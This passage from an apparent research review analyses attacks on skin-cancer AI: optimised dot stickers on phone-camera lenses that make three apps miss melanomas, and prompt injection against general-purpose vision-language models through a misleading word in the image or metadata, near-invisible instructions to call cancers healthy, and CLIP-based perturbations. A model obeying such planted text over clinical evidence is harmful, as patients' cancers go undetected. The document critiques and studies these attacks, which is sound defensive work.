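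For each network, the team computed a pattern of 25 dots that maximized the network's loss on the training images. The attack was untargeted because the apps sort lesions into different sets of diagnoses, so no single wrong diagnosis could be the target for all of them. The team then added each pattern digitally to the test images and ran all 11 networks on the altered images. They counted an attack as successful if the network's answer differed from the true diagnosis, even if the network would have been wrong without the dots. The table shows the results for some of the patterns.

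| Pattern computed on | Nine convolutional networks | ViT-Base-16 | ViT-Small-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 83.1–95.0% | 71.3% | 47.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 79.4–95.3% | 88.5% | 44.3% |
| MobileNetV3 | 42.4–50.2% | 42.0% | 29.2% |
| ViT-Base-16 | 31.7–64.1% | 90.9% | 29.3% |
| Random dots | 15.9–25.4% | 15.3% | 18.8% |

The 95.0% for EfficientNet-B1 is a white-box result, because the attack was developed on the same network it was tested against. Against the other convolutional networks, the attack succeeded at most 94.3% of the time, so the attacker lost very little by not knowing the target. These transfer rates are much higher than those Hirano and colleagues obtained with pixel-level universal patterns. The studies differ in the size of the change and in how they counted successes, but broad coloured spots may also transfer more easily than fine detail.

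ViT-Small-16 resisted every pattern, including the one made to attack it, which succeeded on only 31.0% of the images. But transformers are not safe in general, since ten of the 11 patterns misled ViT-Base-16 on more than 60% of the images.

Oda and Takemoto's accuracy figures suggest that random dots have a small effect, although they conclude from the last row that such dots hardly contribute to errors. Compared with clean images, random dots raised the error rate by between 2 percentage points (VGG-16) and 11 (EfficientNet-B1, from 14.4% to 25.4%). The optimised patterns did far more damage, but a sticker with an arbitrary pattern can still increase errors in some networks.

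### Results on the apps

In September 2024 the team searched the Google and Apple app stores for "skin cancer" and chose three apps whose descriptions mentioned neural networks. DermoApp classifies lesions as melanoma or not melanoma and does all its processing on the device. SkiniveMD is meant for health professionals and covers more than 50 skin conditions. Blemish Types sorts lesions into several diagnoses, including melanoma. The team displayed dermoscopic images from the ISIC 2018 test set on a monitor and photographed them through each app, first with a clean lens and then with each of the 11 stickers. They used 100 melanomas and 50 nevi for DermoApp, but only 20 of each for the other two apps, which took two to three minutes per image.

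| App and lesion | Wrong, clean lens | Wrong, ResNet-18 sticker | Wrong, range over 11 stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DermoApp, melanoma | 33% | 83% | 70–86% |
| DermoApp, nevus | 8% | 6% | 6–26% |
| SkiniveMD, melanoma | 60% | 85% | 60–85% |
| SkiniveMD, nevus | 25% | 25% | 10–25% |
| Blemish Types, melanoma | 15% | 60% | 50–70% |
| Blemish Types, nevus | 15% | 10% | 5–25% |

The headline figure of 50–80% is the share of melanomas that the apps got wrong with a sticker on the lens, including those they also got wrong without one. The ResNet-18 sticker raised the error rate by 50 percentage points for DermoApp, 45 for Blemish Types and 25 for SkiniveMD. SkiniveMD got 12 of the 20 melanomas wrong with a clean lens, and two of the stickers did not increase that number.

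When DermoApp misclassifies a melanoma, it always labels it "not melanoma", and its sensitivity fell from 67% to 17%. The consequences are less clear for the other two apps, because some of their possible wrong answers, such as basal cell carcinoma, still send the patient to a doctor. The team matched each app's labels to the ISIC diagnoses, and the error rates do not separate harmless mistakes from dangerous ones.

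Twenty images are too few for a precise estimate. If an app is wrong on 10 of 20 melanomas, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about 30% to 70%. DermoApp made 83 errors in 100, which gives an interval of 74% to 89%, well above its clean-lens interval of 25% to 43%.

A stricter comparison tracks each image with and without the sticker, using counts reconstructed from the published percentages. With the ResNet-18 sticker, DermoApp misclassified 51 melanomas that it had classified correctly without it, while only one changed from wrong to right. For Blemish Types the counts were nine and none, a split that would occur about 0.4% of the time if the sticker had no effect. The evidence that stickers mislead SkiniveMD is weak. Its counts were seven and two, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Most of the other stickers also raised its error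 rate, but they were tested on the same 20 images and compared with the same clean baseline, so they add less evidence than 11 separate tests would.

SkiniveMD's answers on nevi were unstable. The app made five errors on 20 nevi with the clean lens and five with the same sticker on it, but it got only one nevus wrong both times. Four answers changed from right to wrong and four from wrong to right.

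Oda and Takemoto also report success rates for only the images that an app had classified correctly with a clean lens, which they consider the more rigorous measure. By that measure, the ResNet-18 sticker succeeded on 76.1% of melanomas for DermoApp, 87.5% (seven of eight) for SkiniveMD and 52.9% for Blemish Types. The measure excludes errors the app had already made without the sticker, but it exaggerates the sticker's effect on an unstable app. Photographing the same images again without a sticker would also turn some right answers into wrong ones, and the measure ignores wrong answers that become right.

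### One wrong answer in three attempts

The team photographed each image up to three times. For DermoApp and Blemish Types, a single wrong answer among these attempts made the image count as wrong. If an app errs on a share e of photographs and the errors are independent, the share of images that count as wrong after k attempts is

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

If an app misclassifies 20% of photographs and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Someone who photographs a mole three times and gets "melanoma" twice would probably go to a doctor, yet the experiment would count that melanoma as missed.

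The rule may also inflate the difference between the clean lens and the sticker, depending on how the team scored the clean photographs. The article describes the rule for the apps' predictions in general and does not state that it applied to the clean photographs, but it probably did. For SkiniveMD, the team used the most frequent answer instead because the app's unstable predictions lowered its accuracy, which suggests that they had repeated the clean photographs too. The table shows the error rate per photograph implied by the published melanoma results for the ResNet-18 sticker, assuming three independent attempts with the sticker.

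| App | With sticker | Clean lens, if scored by the same rule | Clean lens, if scored on one photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DermoApp | 45% | 12–13% | 33% |
| Blemish Types | 26% | 5% | 15% |

If the same scoring rule applied throughout, the sticker more than tripled DermoApp's error rate on melanomas. If the clean baseline came from single photographs, the real increase would be about 12 percentage points instead of 50, and the scoring would account for the difference.

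Independence is an extreme assumption, though. A fixed mount held the tablet in front of the same displayed image, so the attempts must have been very similar and the app's answers would often have agreed. If they had always agreed, the rule would have made no difference and the published rates would also have been the rates per photograph. The true rates lie somewhere between these extremes. Reporting every attempt separately, or only the first, would have avoided the problem.

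With two possible answers and three independent attempts, the majority rule used for SkiniveMD lowers error rates that are below 50% and raises those above 50%. An error rate of 20% per photograph, for example, becomes about 10%. SkiniveMD's figures are therefore not directly comparable with those of the other two apps.

### The missing control sticker

The attack adds two things to the clean-lens baseline, a film over the lens and an optimised pattern of dots on the film. The digital stage tested random dots to separate the effect of the pattern from that of dots in general. Oda and Takemoto report no test of the apps with a blank sticker or one with random dots. They found similar success rates with several kinds of film, which they take as a sign that the dots matter more than the material, but all of those films had dots on them.

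The results of the 11 stickers make this gap more important. If the optimisation caused the errors, patterns that transferred well between the surrogates should also have worked best on the apps. But the correlation between the stickers' average digital transfer and DermoApp's errors on melanoma is only about 0.1. In the digital tests, ResNet-18's pattern had an average success rate of 83.5% on the other networks, and ViT-Base-16's only 44%. Yet the ViT-Base-16 sticker made DermoApp miss the most melanomas, 86%.

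One explanation is that DermoApp's network resembles none of the surrogates, so an attack's success on them predicts little about its success on the app. Another is that almost any dotted film would have made the app miss melanomas, by tinting the image or blurring the detail that distinguishes a melanoma from a nevus. The photographs taken through the sticker show slight colour shifts, and Du-Harpur and colleagues found that a change of colour balance alone can reverse a network's diagnosis. Testing a random-dot sticker would help distinguish between these explanations. If it caused as many missed melanomas as the others, the apps would have a more ordinary problem than an adversarial attack, because a scratched lens or a cheap protective film might also make them miss a melanoma.

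Li and colleagues could partly answer this objection because their stickers produced the specific wrong label they had chosen. An untargeted attack cannot provide this evidence because it aims for any wrong label.

### Why melanomas fared worse than nevi

In the digital tests, the dots pushed most images towards one diagnosis, vascular lesion. When the team added ResNet-18's pattern to the images given to VGG-16, the network classified 75.0% to 86.8% of the images in each other class as vascular lesions. Vascular lesions are rare, at 1.4% of the test images, as are dermatofibromas, the diagnosis that Hirano and colleagues' patterns tended to produce.

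The vascular lesions in this collection are benign, which may explain the difference on DermoApp. Any benign diagnosis counts as "not melanoma", so an attack that pushed every image to one would make the app wrong on every melanoma and right on every nevus. With the ResNet-18 sticker, DermoApp came fairly close to that, misclassifying 83% of melanomas and 6% of nevi.

This explanation fits Blemish Types less well. If the app had started calling nevi vascular lesions, those answers should have counted as errors, unless the team's label matching treated the two as equivalent, but its errors on nevi fell slightly, from three to two. The sticker may have pushed that app towards "nevus". Oda and Takemoto report that the stickers sometimes corrected mistakes by moving an image to the nevus class. A network that can no longer detect the signs of melanoma may fall back on the most common diagnosis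 in its training images.

The apps also had more trouble with melanomas even without stickers. With a clean lens, DermoApp was wrong on 33% of melanomas and 8% of nevi, so many of the melanomas it got right were probably close enough to its threshold that a small change to the image could flip the result. That cannot be the whole reason, because Blemish Types had the same clean-lens error rate, 15%, for both kinds of lesion.

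VGG-16 showed some of the same resistance among nevi, classifying 13.9% of them correctly under attack, compared with 4.5% of melanomas. The article also reports that MobileNetV3 classified 65.0% of nevi correctly, but this conflicts with its other results. Nevi make up two thirds of the test set, so the attack's overall success rate could then be at most 56%, but the article gives 79.4%.

Whatever the cause, the stickers led the apps to miss melanomas, whereas the pen marks and scale bars in Winkler and colleagues' experiments mainly produced false alarms. Missed melanomas are more dangerous for the patient, and an attacker does not have to target this kind of error to cause it.

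### Photographs of a monitor

Oda and Takemoto displayed the lesions on a monitor to avoid the ethical problems of experimenting on patients. This also let them show every app the same lesions under the same light. But a monitor is flat and emits its own light, and its colours and pixel grid affect the photograph. With a clean lens, DermoApp classified 75.3% of the images correctly, well below the 96.8% its developer claims, and the team thinks the displayed images may account for some of the difference.

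The fixed mount probably helped the attack by keeping the camera at a constant distance and at right angles to the screen, so the lesion always appeared in about the same place behind the dots. A person holding a phone would move and tilt it. Li and colleagues varied the angle and distance, and their stickers still worked, but on objects that fill much more of the frame. SkiniveMD asks for dermoscopic images when it assesses cancer risk, which normally means fitting a dermatoscope over the camera. The sticker would then sit between two sets of lenses, an arrangement the experiment did not include.

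The team also did not ask observers whether they could see the pattern, although Allyn and colleagues had done so for their altered files. The team describes the change as imperceptible and shows a few example photographs. Li and colleagues stopped at six dots in their physical tests to keep the sticker inconspicuous, while Oda and Takemoto used 25, although some overlapped. A sticker also stays on the lens between skin checks, so the phone's owner might notice the tint in other pictures.

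### The apps since the experiment

None of the three developers appears to have replied publicly to the study, and no other team appears to have repeated it. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Skin cancer detection apps shown vulnerable to camera sticker hacks study finds* quotes the researchers but no developer. Its claim that the attack requires no technical skill is true only of putting a finished sticker on a lens, because somebody first has to train surrogate networks and compute the pattern.

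Skinive (2025) published a manual for Skinive.MD two months before the study appeared, and it describes the app as "NOT a diagnostic tool". The app checks the quality of each photograph and prompts the user to retake it if necessary. In the experiment, the app still returned diagnoses with the stickers in place, so any such check in the version tested did not stop the attack. The manual also advises users to repeat the test after 24 hours if the result is unexpected. This would not help if the sticker were still on the lens, and a patient hoping for a benign result may not find one unexpected and so may not repeat the test.

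Users of Skinive.MD can also choose an existing picture from the phone's gallery, so anyone who wants a false reading of their own mole could submit an edited file without using a sticker. The sticker matters more for altering photographs that somebody else takes.

At least two of the apps remained in use in 2026. AppGoblin, a site that collects app-store data, lists about 35,400 installs on its *SkiniveMD* page and a latest Google Play update on 25 February 2026. Its *Blemish Types, Skin Cancer ID* page lists about 5,600 installs and an update on 17 May 2026. It is unclear whether DermoApp is still available. The error rates apply to the versions the team tested between September 2024 and early 2025. An update may replace the classifier, so current versions could be more or less vulnerable.

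Skinive now offers its image analysis to insurers, telemedicine providers and other app developers, according to *Skinive expands AI skin health platform beyond checks* (Salivio, 2026). If those services use the same classifier as SkiniveMD, they would share its weaknesses. The company's chief executive told Salivio that the technology should not create "false confidence", but the article does not mention attacks on the camera.

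Three apps are also a small sample. A European review described by Dermatology Times counted 420 dermatology apps in early 2024, many of which had little scientific validation even for ordinary use.

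## A misleading word shown to general-purpose AI models

A person worried about a mole can send a photograph to a general-purpose AI model such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude instead of using a skin-cancer app. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health or wellness questions every week. These programs are vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, found that a single wrong word in the corner of a dermoscopic image, or in the data stored with it, reversed nearly every correct diagnosis.

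### How a written word enters the diagnosis

An ordinary skin-lesion classifier, such as a ResNet-50, cannot interpret the word "benign" beside a mole as text. It processes the word as a group of dark strokes, the same kind of mark as the surgical ink in Winkler and colleagues' experiment.

In a vision-language model, an image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A language model combines these with the user's question and produces the answer piece by piece. The probability of a whole answer is

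P(y | I, x) = P(y₁ | I, x) × P(y₂ | I, x, y₁) × …

Here I is the image, x is the question, and y₁, y₂, … are the successive pieces of the answer. Vision-language models can recognise writing in photographs, so a word in the image can affect the answer much as a word in the question would. The formula does not mark the writing in I as less trustworthy than the user's text.

The attacker needs only a program that can add text to a picture, and does not need gradients, a surrogate model or repeated queries. The perturbation budget ε does not apply, since the word can be plainly visible.

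Güler and colleagues call this prompt injection. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026) defines that term as input that a model interprets as instructions rather than data. The word "benign" alone gives no instruction and is more like a false label, so it fits the definition loosely. A filter that looks only for commands would probably let it through.

### Fifty-two lesions and one wrong word

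In April 2026, Güler and colleagues submitted 52 dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive to Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 through the companies' ordinary web interfaces. Of these images, 26 were of nevi and 26 of invasive melanomas, all with diagnoses confirmed under the microscope.

Each image had four versions. One was unaltered, one had a small word in a corner, one had the word in the file's metadata (text stored alongside the pixels, such as the date or camera model), and one had it in both places. The word was "malign" for every nevus and "benign" for every melanoma, so it was always wrong. The team submitted each version to each model three times, for a total of 1,872 diagnoses.

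Each model was prompted to classify the lesion as benign or malignant, give a confidence score from 0 to 100, and provide seven details such as the patient's age and the lesion's size. The table's accuracy figures cover all 156 answers per model and version, while its counts use the majority of the three answers.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Melanomas flagged, clean | Nevi cleared, clean | Accuracy, wrong word added |
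|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2% | 16 of 26 | 17 of 26 | 0–0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 4 of 26 | 26 of 26 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 10 of 26 | 20 of 26 | 0–1.9% |

Wherever the team put the word, each model misdiagnosed every lesion that it had diagnosed correctly, by majority, without the word. The 1.9% for GPT-5.4 comes from three correct answers about a single melanoma. The model had called this lesion benign on the clean image but called it malignant when the word "benign" appeared in the corner.

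Average accuracy on the seven other items barely changed, from 45.9% without the word to 44.3% with it, so the false diagnosis came with much the same description as before. This is weak evidence that the models still examined the lesion, because some items concerned the patient's age or family history, which nobody can read from a close-up of a mole. Güler and colleagues included these questions deliberately and found that the models answered them anyway.

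Only the estimates of lesion size became measurably worse, from 60.5% correct to 53.2%. Size is also the only visible warning sign of melanoma among the seven. The word may have influenced the models' size estimates as well as their diagnoses.

### What copying the word would produce

A program that ignored the image and copied the word would score exactly 0% in this experiment. The results suggest that the models did little else. Suppose that a model copies the word in a share c of cases and otherwise answers with its clean accuracy a. When the word is always wrong, its accuracy is

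(1 − c) × a

GPT-5.4's accuracy was 58.3% without the word and 1.9% with a misleading word in the corner. If the model either follows the word or answers as it would have without it, these figures imply that it followed the word about 97% of the time. It should then score about 99% if the word were always right, but the methods list no such condition, so this prediction is untested. They also list no condition with a neutral word such as "left", which would show whether any writing in the corner lowers accuracy. General confusion is an unlikely explanation, though, because the errors went in both directions and nearly always matched the word.

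The attacker in this experiment knew every diagnosis in advance, so Güler and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound. This caveat applies more to the accuracy figure than to the danger, because someone who wants a benign reading can write "benign" on every image without knowing which lesions are melanomas. If the models also copied the word on nevi, they would get all 26 nevi right and all 26 melanomas wrong. Their accuracy would be 50%, a drop of only 8 to 12 percentage points, but they would no longer detect any cancer.

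The word "benign" could cause additional misses only among melanomas that a model detected without it. Gemini already missed 22 of the 26, so the word could make it miss at most four more. With the word added, GPT-5.4 missed ten melanomas that it had previously flagged, and Claude missed 16 that it had previously flagged.

None of the three models was clearly better than guessing on the clean images. Claude, the best, was right on 33 of 52 by majority vote, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 75%. The published interval of 54.4% to 69.4% is too narrow because it treats three answers about the same image as answers about three different images. The lesions were also hard to classify, since many of the nevi were atypical or dysplastic, meaning they had irregular features and could resemble melanomas. However, some of these public images may have been in the models' training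 data, which Güler and colleagues think would, if anything, have raised the clean scores.

When a model diagnoses this poorly, it may do better to follow a written label. Claude called 16 of 26 melanomas and 9 of 26 nevi malignant, so its verdict of "malignant" multiplies the odds of melanoma by 16/9, or about 1.8. A label that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of the diagnosis it gives by 9. If melanoma and nevus are equally likely beforehand, a lesion that Claude calls malignant but such a label calls benign has odds of melanoma of 1.8 to 9, or a 17% chance. The label should outweigh Claude's verdict if such labels are right more than 64% of the time, and most labels on medical images probably are.

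The argument is weaker for Gemini, which classified four melanomas and no nevi as malignant. Its "malignant" verdicts were all correct in this small sample, yet the misleading word reversed all four. The experiment does not show that any of the models compares evidence in this way.

### When the model recognises what is in the picture

Testing models on images they interpret well would help distinguish poor vision from excessive reliance on text. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, though with surgical video and older models. In one part of the study, they showed four models ten clips with visible bleeding and added text to every frame saying there was no bleeding.

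| Model | Bleeding detected, clean | Bleeding detected, false text added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100% | 42% |

The false text greatly reduced accuracy, but none of the models came near 0%. Clear visual evidence may therefore offer some protection, although the test used only ten clips, and its wording and task differed from those of the skin experiment. The reverse attack, a false report of bleeding on clips that showed none, cut Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 90% to 67%.

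Inconspicuous text could also cause errors. When Zhang and colleagues styled the text like the device information on a surgical monitor, GPT-o4-mini-high made as many errors as it did with the obvious overlay, while the other three models made fewer. Dermoscopic images may contain scale bars and other legitimate markings, so a small label might also go unnoticed there.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. These intermediate answers also became less accurate under attack, so the researchers concluded that the text disrupts perception as well as the final decision. But the models' written steps may not reflect how they reached the answer. Asking for the steps raised accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% for Qwen but lowered it from 50% to 37% for GPT-o4-mini-high.

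Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally warned that a watermark in the video did not match the scene. Güler and colleagues tested only one prompt, and its nine fixed items left no obvious place for such a warning. A model asked an open question about a mole might mention the word in the corner.

### Repeated answers and stated confidence

Asking the same question again would not have exposed the attack on the skin images. Over three attempts, the three models gave conflicting answers for 15.4% to 25.0% of the images without the added word, and for at most 1.9% with it. Copying the word would explain the change, since the word is the same on every attempt while a doubtful visual judgement may vary. The models' answers were therefore most consistent when they were wrong, although some developers and users treat consistency as a sign of reliability.

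The stated confidence was no more useful as a warning.

| Model | Confidence, clean | Word in image | Word in metadata | Word in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 66.3 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.9 | 89.4 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 77.7 | 75.3 | 82.4 |

The model writes this confidence score as part of its answer, and the score may not come from a calculation of how likely the diagnosis is, as a skin-lesion classifier's probability does. The score was unreliable even without an attack. Gemini reported the highest confidence of the three models but missed most of the melanomas.

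### How the metadata could reach the model

The metadata result is the hardest to explain because an image encoder processes pixels, and metadata contains none. Yet the hidden word alone cut accuracy to between 0% and 0.6% on all three services. A web service might add a file's caption to the user's question, or give the model a tool that can open the file. Güler and colleagues could not inspect the services, and they claim no mechanism. They did not establish which metadata fields the services use or at what stage.

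The word may also have carried over from an earlier upload. The methods section describes the three rounds as independent but does not mention whether each image went into a new chat, or whether the team switched off features that carry information between chats. If a service had kept the visible word from an earlier upload of the same lesion, the metadata version would have seemed to work even if the model had not read the metadata. Researchers could check this by submitting only the metadata version from fresh accounts, then repeating the test through a programming interface that passes on only the pixels.

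If the effect is real, a doctor looking at the picture would see nothing wrong, although a clinic could strip the metadata before analysis. Güler and colleagues tested no countermeasures. They also point out that such text can be present without anyone intending harm, because a screenshot from a teaching file or a file exported from a hospital system may already contain a diagnosis. That diagnosis would usually be correct, but it could still hide how little the model had learned from the lesion itself.

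The team also cautions that the images included no patients with the two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types and no cancers other than melanoma, that it tried only single words, and that the results are for the model versions available in April 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on later versions.

### Hidden instructions in cancer images

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) had earlier used full instructions instead of single words. They collected 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscopy and photography of melanomas. They asked four models to describe each image and added an instruction to name the organ but state that it looked healthy. They placed the instruction in the user's prompt, in the image itself or in an image sent just before it.

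| Model | Lesions missed, no instruction | Lesions missed, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues ran 594 attacks. They define the attack success rate as the difference between the two miss rates, which is 67 percentage points for GPT-4o. They did not count an answer as a miss if the model refused to give false information or openly stated that it was ignoring the lesion as instructed.

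The team made some of the instructions nearly invisible by writing them in tiny type or in dark grey on black, a difference of 17 grey levels out of 255. With these instructions, GPT-4o and Reka Core missed about as many lesions as they did with large, clear text. Low contrast partly protected the Claude models, lowering the miss rate from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dark corners in a dermoscopic image would offer a similar background for hidden text, though the study did not test this.

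Clusmann and colleagues also tried to prevent the attack. Reminding the model to follow the highest ethical standards reduced the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but did not significantly help the other models. Having a second copy of the model check the first copy's answer for malicious content did not solve the problem either.

Three melanomas are too few to estimate a rate for skin cancer, and the study could not measure false alarms because every image showed a cancer. Its results also cannot be used to judge whether newer models are easier to mislead than older ones, because Clusmann and colleagues chose highly suspicious lesions and asked for a description, while Güler and colleagues used difficult lesions and forced a choice between two answers.

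### Pixel attacks on vision-language models

Vision-language models are also neural networks with gradients, so an attacker can use pixel perturbations against them too. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, combined this approach with written text. Their attack first uses a segmentation program to outline the lesion, then restricts the changes to square patches of the background. GPT-4 writes a plausible false diagnosis, and the attacker prints it on a blank white image, which serves as the starting point for a target. The attacker then looks for a perturbation δ that maximises

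E[cos(E_s(τ(I + δ)), E_s(τ(I_target)))]

Here E_s is a surrogate image encoder, τ is a random crop, and cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The outer E is the average over random crops. The altered image's encoding moves towards that of the target, which began as a page of text, although no words appear in the altered image. A further term shifts the surrogate's attention from the lesion to the altered background.

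Ghosh and colleagues computed the perturbations on four versions of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, and tested them on other models without access to those models' weights. On dermoscopic images, the attack scored 0.51 against GPT-5, 0.48 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.81 against the open model InternVL. The scores are a GPT-4 model's ratings of how far each diagnosis moved from the one for the clean image, not the share of lesions misdiagnosed. Some of the movement may be ordinary variation in the diagnoses, which was considerable for Güler and colleagues' clean images.

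The claim that people cannot see the changes is doubtful. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 grey levels, at least three times as much as Finlayson and colleagues had used. Medical interns gave the altered images an average quality score of 3.5 out of 5, where 3 means noticeable but interpretable changes and 5 means indistinguishable from the original. Inconsistencies in the article also reduce confidence in its figures. It lists SkinCAP, a skin-image collection, as the source of the retinal photographs, and it labels two columns of ultrasound results "predicted".

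An attacker with the weights needs a much smaller change. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, attacked BioMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images, on the skin-lesion collection DermaMNIST. BioMedCLIP compares an image with a short description of each possible diagnosis and chooses the closest:

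diagnosis = arg maxₖ cos(f(x), g(tₖ))

In this formula, f(x) is the encoding of image x, and g(tₖ) is the encoding of the description of diagnosis k. Ten steps of PGD, changing each pixel value by at most one grey level, reduced accuracy from 35.6% to 0%. The model was a weak classifier even before the attack. DermaMNIST consists of shrunken HAM10000 images, and two thirds of them show nevi, so answering "nevus" every time would have scored far higher than 35.6%.

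Vision-language models made for dermatology also exist, but published gradient-based attacks on them are hard to find. *SkinCLIP-VL* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that combines an unchanged CLIP image encoder with a Qwen language model adapted to skin cancer. If the encoder is a public version of CLIP, an attacker could compute gradients through it without obtaining the rest of the system. Whether the resulting perturbations would change the diagnosis is untested.

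## Who could gain from a false reading, and what it would do to patients

A computed perturbation, a sticker on a lens and a misleading word require different kinds of access, so different people could use them. The table compares the main experiments, including the studies of pen marks and scale bars. Those studies did not involve an attack, but an attacker could copy the changes they made to images.

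| Experiment | What the attacker must touch | What the attacker must know about the model | Would a person notice? | Tested on a product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (2018 experiment) | File | Weights, or a similar surrogate | Probably not, but no test with observers | No |
| Adversarial patch (2018 experiment) | File | Weights, or a similar surrogate | Yes | No |
| Universal pattern (Hirano and colleagues) | Every file | Weights | Probably not, but no test with observers | No |
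| Generator (Allyn and colleagues) | File | Weights | Two observers could not tell | No |
| Universal pattern from queries (Koga and Takemoto) | Every file | Output probabilities | Probably not | No |
| Colour shift or rotation (Du-Harpur and colleagues) | File or camera | Output probabilities | It may pass for ordinary variation | No |
| Altered skin (Kügler and colleagues) | Skin | Nothing | Yes, but it may look routine | No |
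| Pen marks and scale bars (Winkler and colleagues) | Skin or file | Nothing | Yes, but they look routine | Yes, approved classifiers |
| Stickers (Oda and Takemoto) | Lens | Nothing, but needs surrogates | Possibly | Yes, three phone apps |
| Wrong word in the image (Güler and colleagues) | File | Nothing | Yes | Yes, three general-purpose models |
| Wrong word in the metadata (Güler and colleagues) | Metadata | Nothing | Not from the picture | Yes, the same three models |

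None of the pixel-level attacks in the table was tested on a product. The manipulations that did mislead products require little or no knowledge of the model, and most leave visible traces. A patient can alter the skin and, at home, the phone. A clinician usually has access to the skin, the camera and the file, while an outsider would first have to get into the clinic or its computers.

### Clinicians, insurers and the price of a diagnosis

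Finlayson and colleagues argue that money is the most likely motive. They cite an estimate that medical fraud cost the United States as much as $272 billion in 2011. Many American dermatologists are paid a fee for each service, so they earn more by performing more procedures. A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations.

An insurer could try to stop such fraud by paying for surgery only if a classifier confirms from the dermoscopic image that it is necessary. A dishonest dermatologist could then perturb images of benign moles before submitting them, so that the classifier calls the moles malignant. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the dermatologist would choose borderline lesions. Experts often disagree about these, so a human reviewing the image would have no clear reason to reject the claim.

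The argument depends on a 2018 prediction that insurers would come to require this kind of confirmation, and on the check being strict enough to make tampering worthwhile. The algorithm in the PROVE-AI study flagged 318 of 508 benign lesions without any tampering. With a check like that, the dermatologist would get paid for 63% of the needless operations by submitting unaltered photographs. They would get some of the rest approved by photographing each mole several times and submitting only the photograph that the classifier flagged.

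The fraud is hard to spot in a single borderline image, but it can show up in a dermatologist's overall results. A pathologist examines the tissue after each operation, and an insurer that collects the results can work out what share of the dermatologist's operations found melanoma. In the PROVE-AI figures, 92 of the 410 flagged lesions were melanomas, or 22%. If the dermatologist also got approval to operate on all 190 benign lesions that were correctly cleared, the share would fall to 15%. An insurer could detect a difference of that size over hundreds of patients, although it might attribute the difference to a cautious doctor.

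An insurer could have the opposite motive. Finlayson and colleagues give an example from eye care, where a rule might require insurers to pay for surgery whenever a deep learning system confirms diabetic retinopathy. The insurer cannot change the rule, but it could add perturbations to mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualify. This makes sense only if an independent party runs the classifier, because an insurer that ran it could raise the threshold instead. For melanoma, the scheme might cost the insurer money, since it could later have to pay to treat advanced cancer.

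Drug companies might also gain from a false reading. Tumour size on a scan is often used to judge whether a cancer drug works, and Finlayson and colleagues point out that a company could alter the scans if a regulator relied on software to measure them. Patients might also want a false alarm if a classifier decides who sees a specialist first. Someone tired of waiting could try to make their case look more urgent by drawing a pen mark beside a mole.

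These cases are hypothetical. The Florida dermatologist illustrates the motive, but Finlayson and colleagues do not suggest that he altered any images. Three of them wrote in *Science* in 2019 that nobody had yet found an adversarial attack in health care. The wrongdoing on record in skin-cancer software concerns marketing. Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020) report in *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* that the US Federal Trade Commission fined the marketers of two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, for deceptive claims about the apps' accuracy.

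### Sending a different picture

A fraudster could submit a photograph of somebody else's melanoma instead of using an adversarial attack. Finlayson and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that medical images, including photographs of skin, are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones and search all previous submissions for pictures of the same person under another name. A perturbed image of the patient's own skin would pass both checks because the perturbation leaves the identifying features unchanged.

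The two checks work better for some images than for others. The first requires an earlier picture of the same area, which may not exist for a new mole, and a dermoscopic close-up shows only a small patch of skin to compare. The second finds only people whose images are already in the database, so a dermatologist with a private stock of melanoma photographs could use each one once without this check detecting it.

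Realistic generated images weaken the reply further, because a newly generated melanoma would not match any earlier submission. An attacker could also start with the patient's own photograph and change only the lesion, so that the surrounding skin would still match in an identity check. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) made this second kind of alteration to mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*.

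They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to produce images and a second to distinguish them from real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks. One generator inserted cancerous tissue into normal mammograms, and another removed it from mammograms that showed cancer. They then tested the altered images on a breast-cancer classifier they had built, which had an AUROC of 0.82 on real images.

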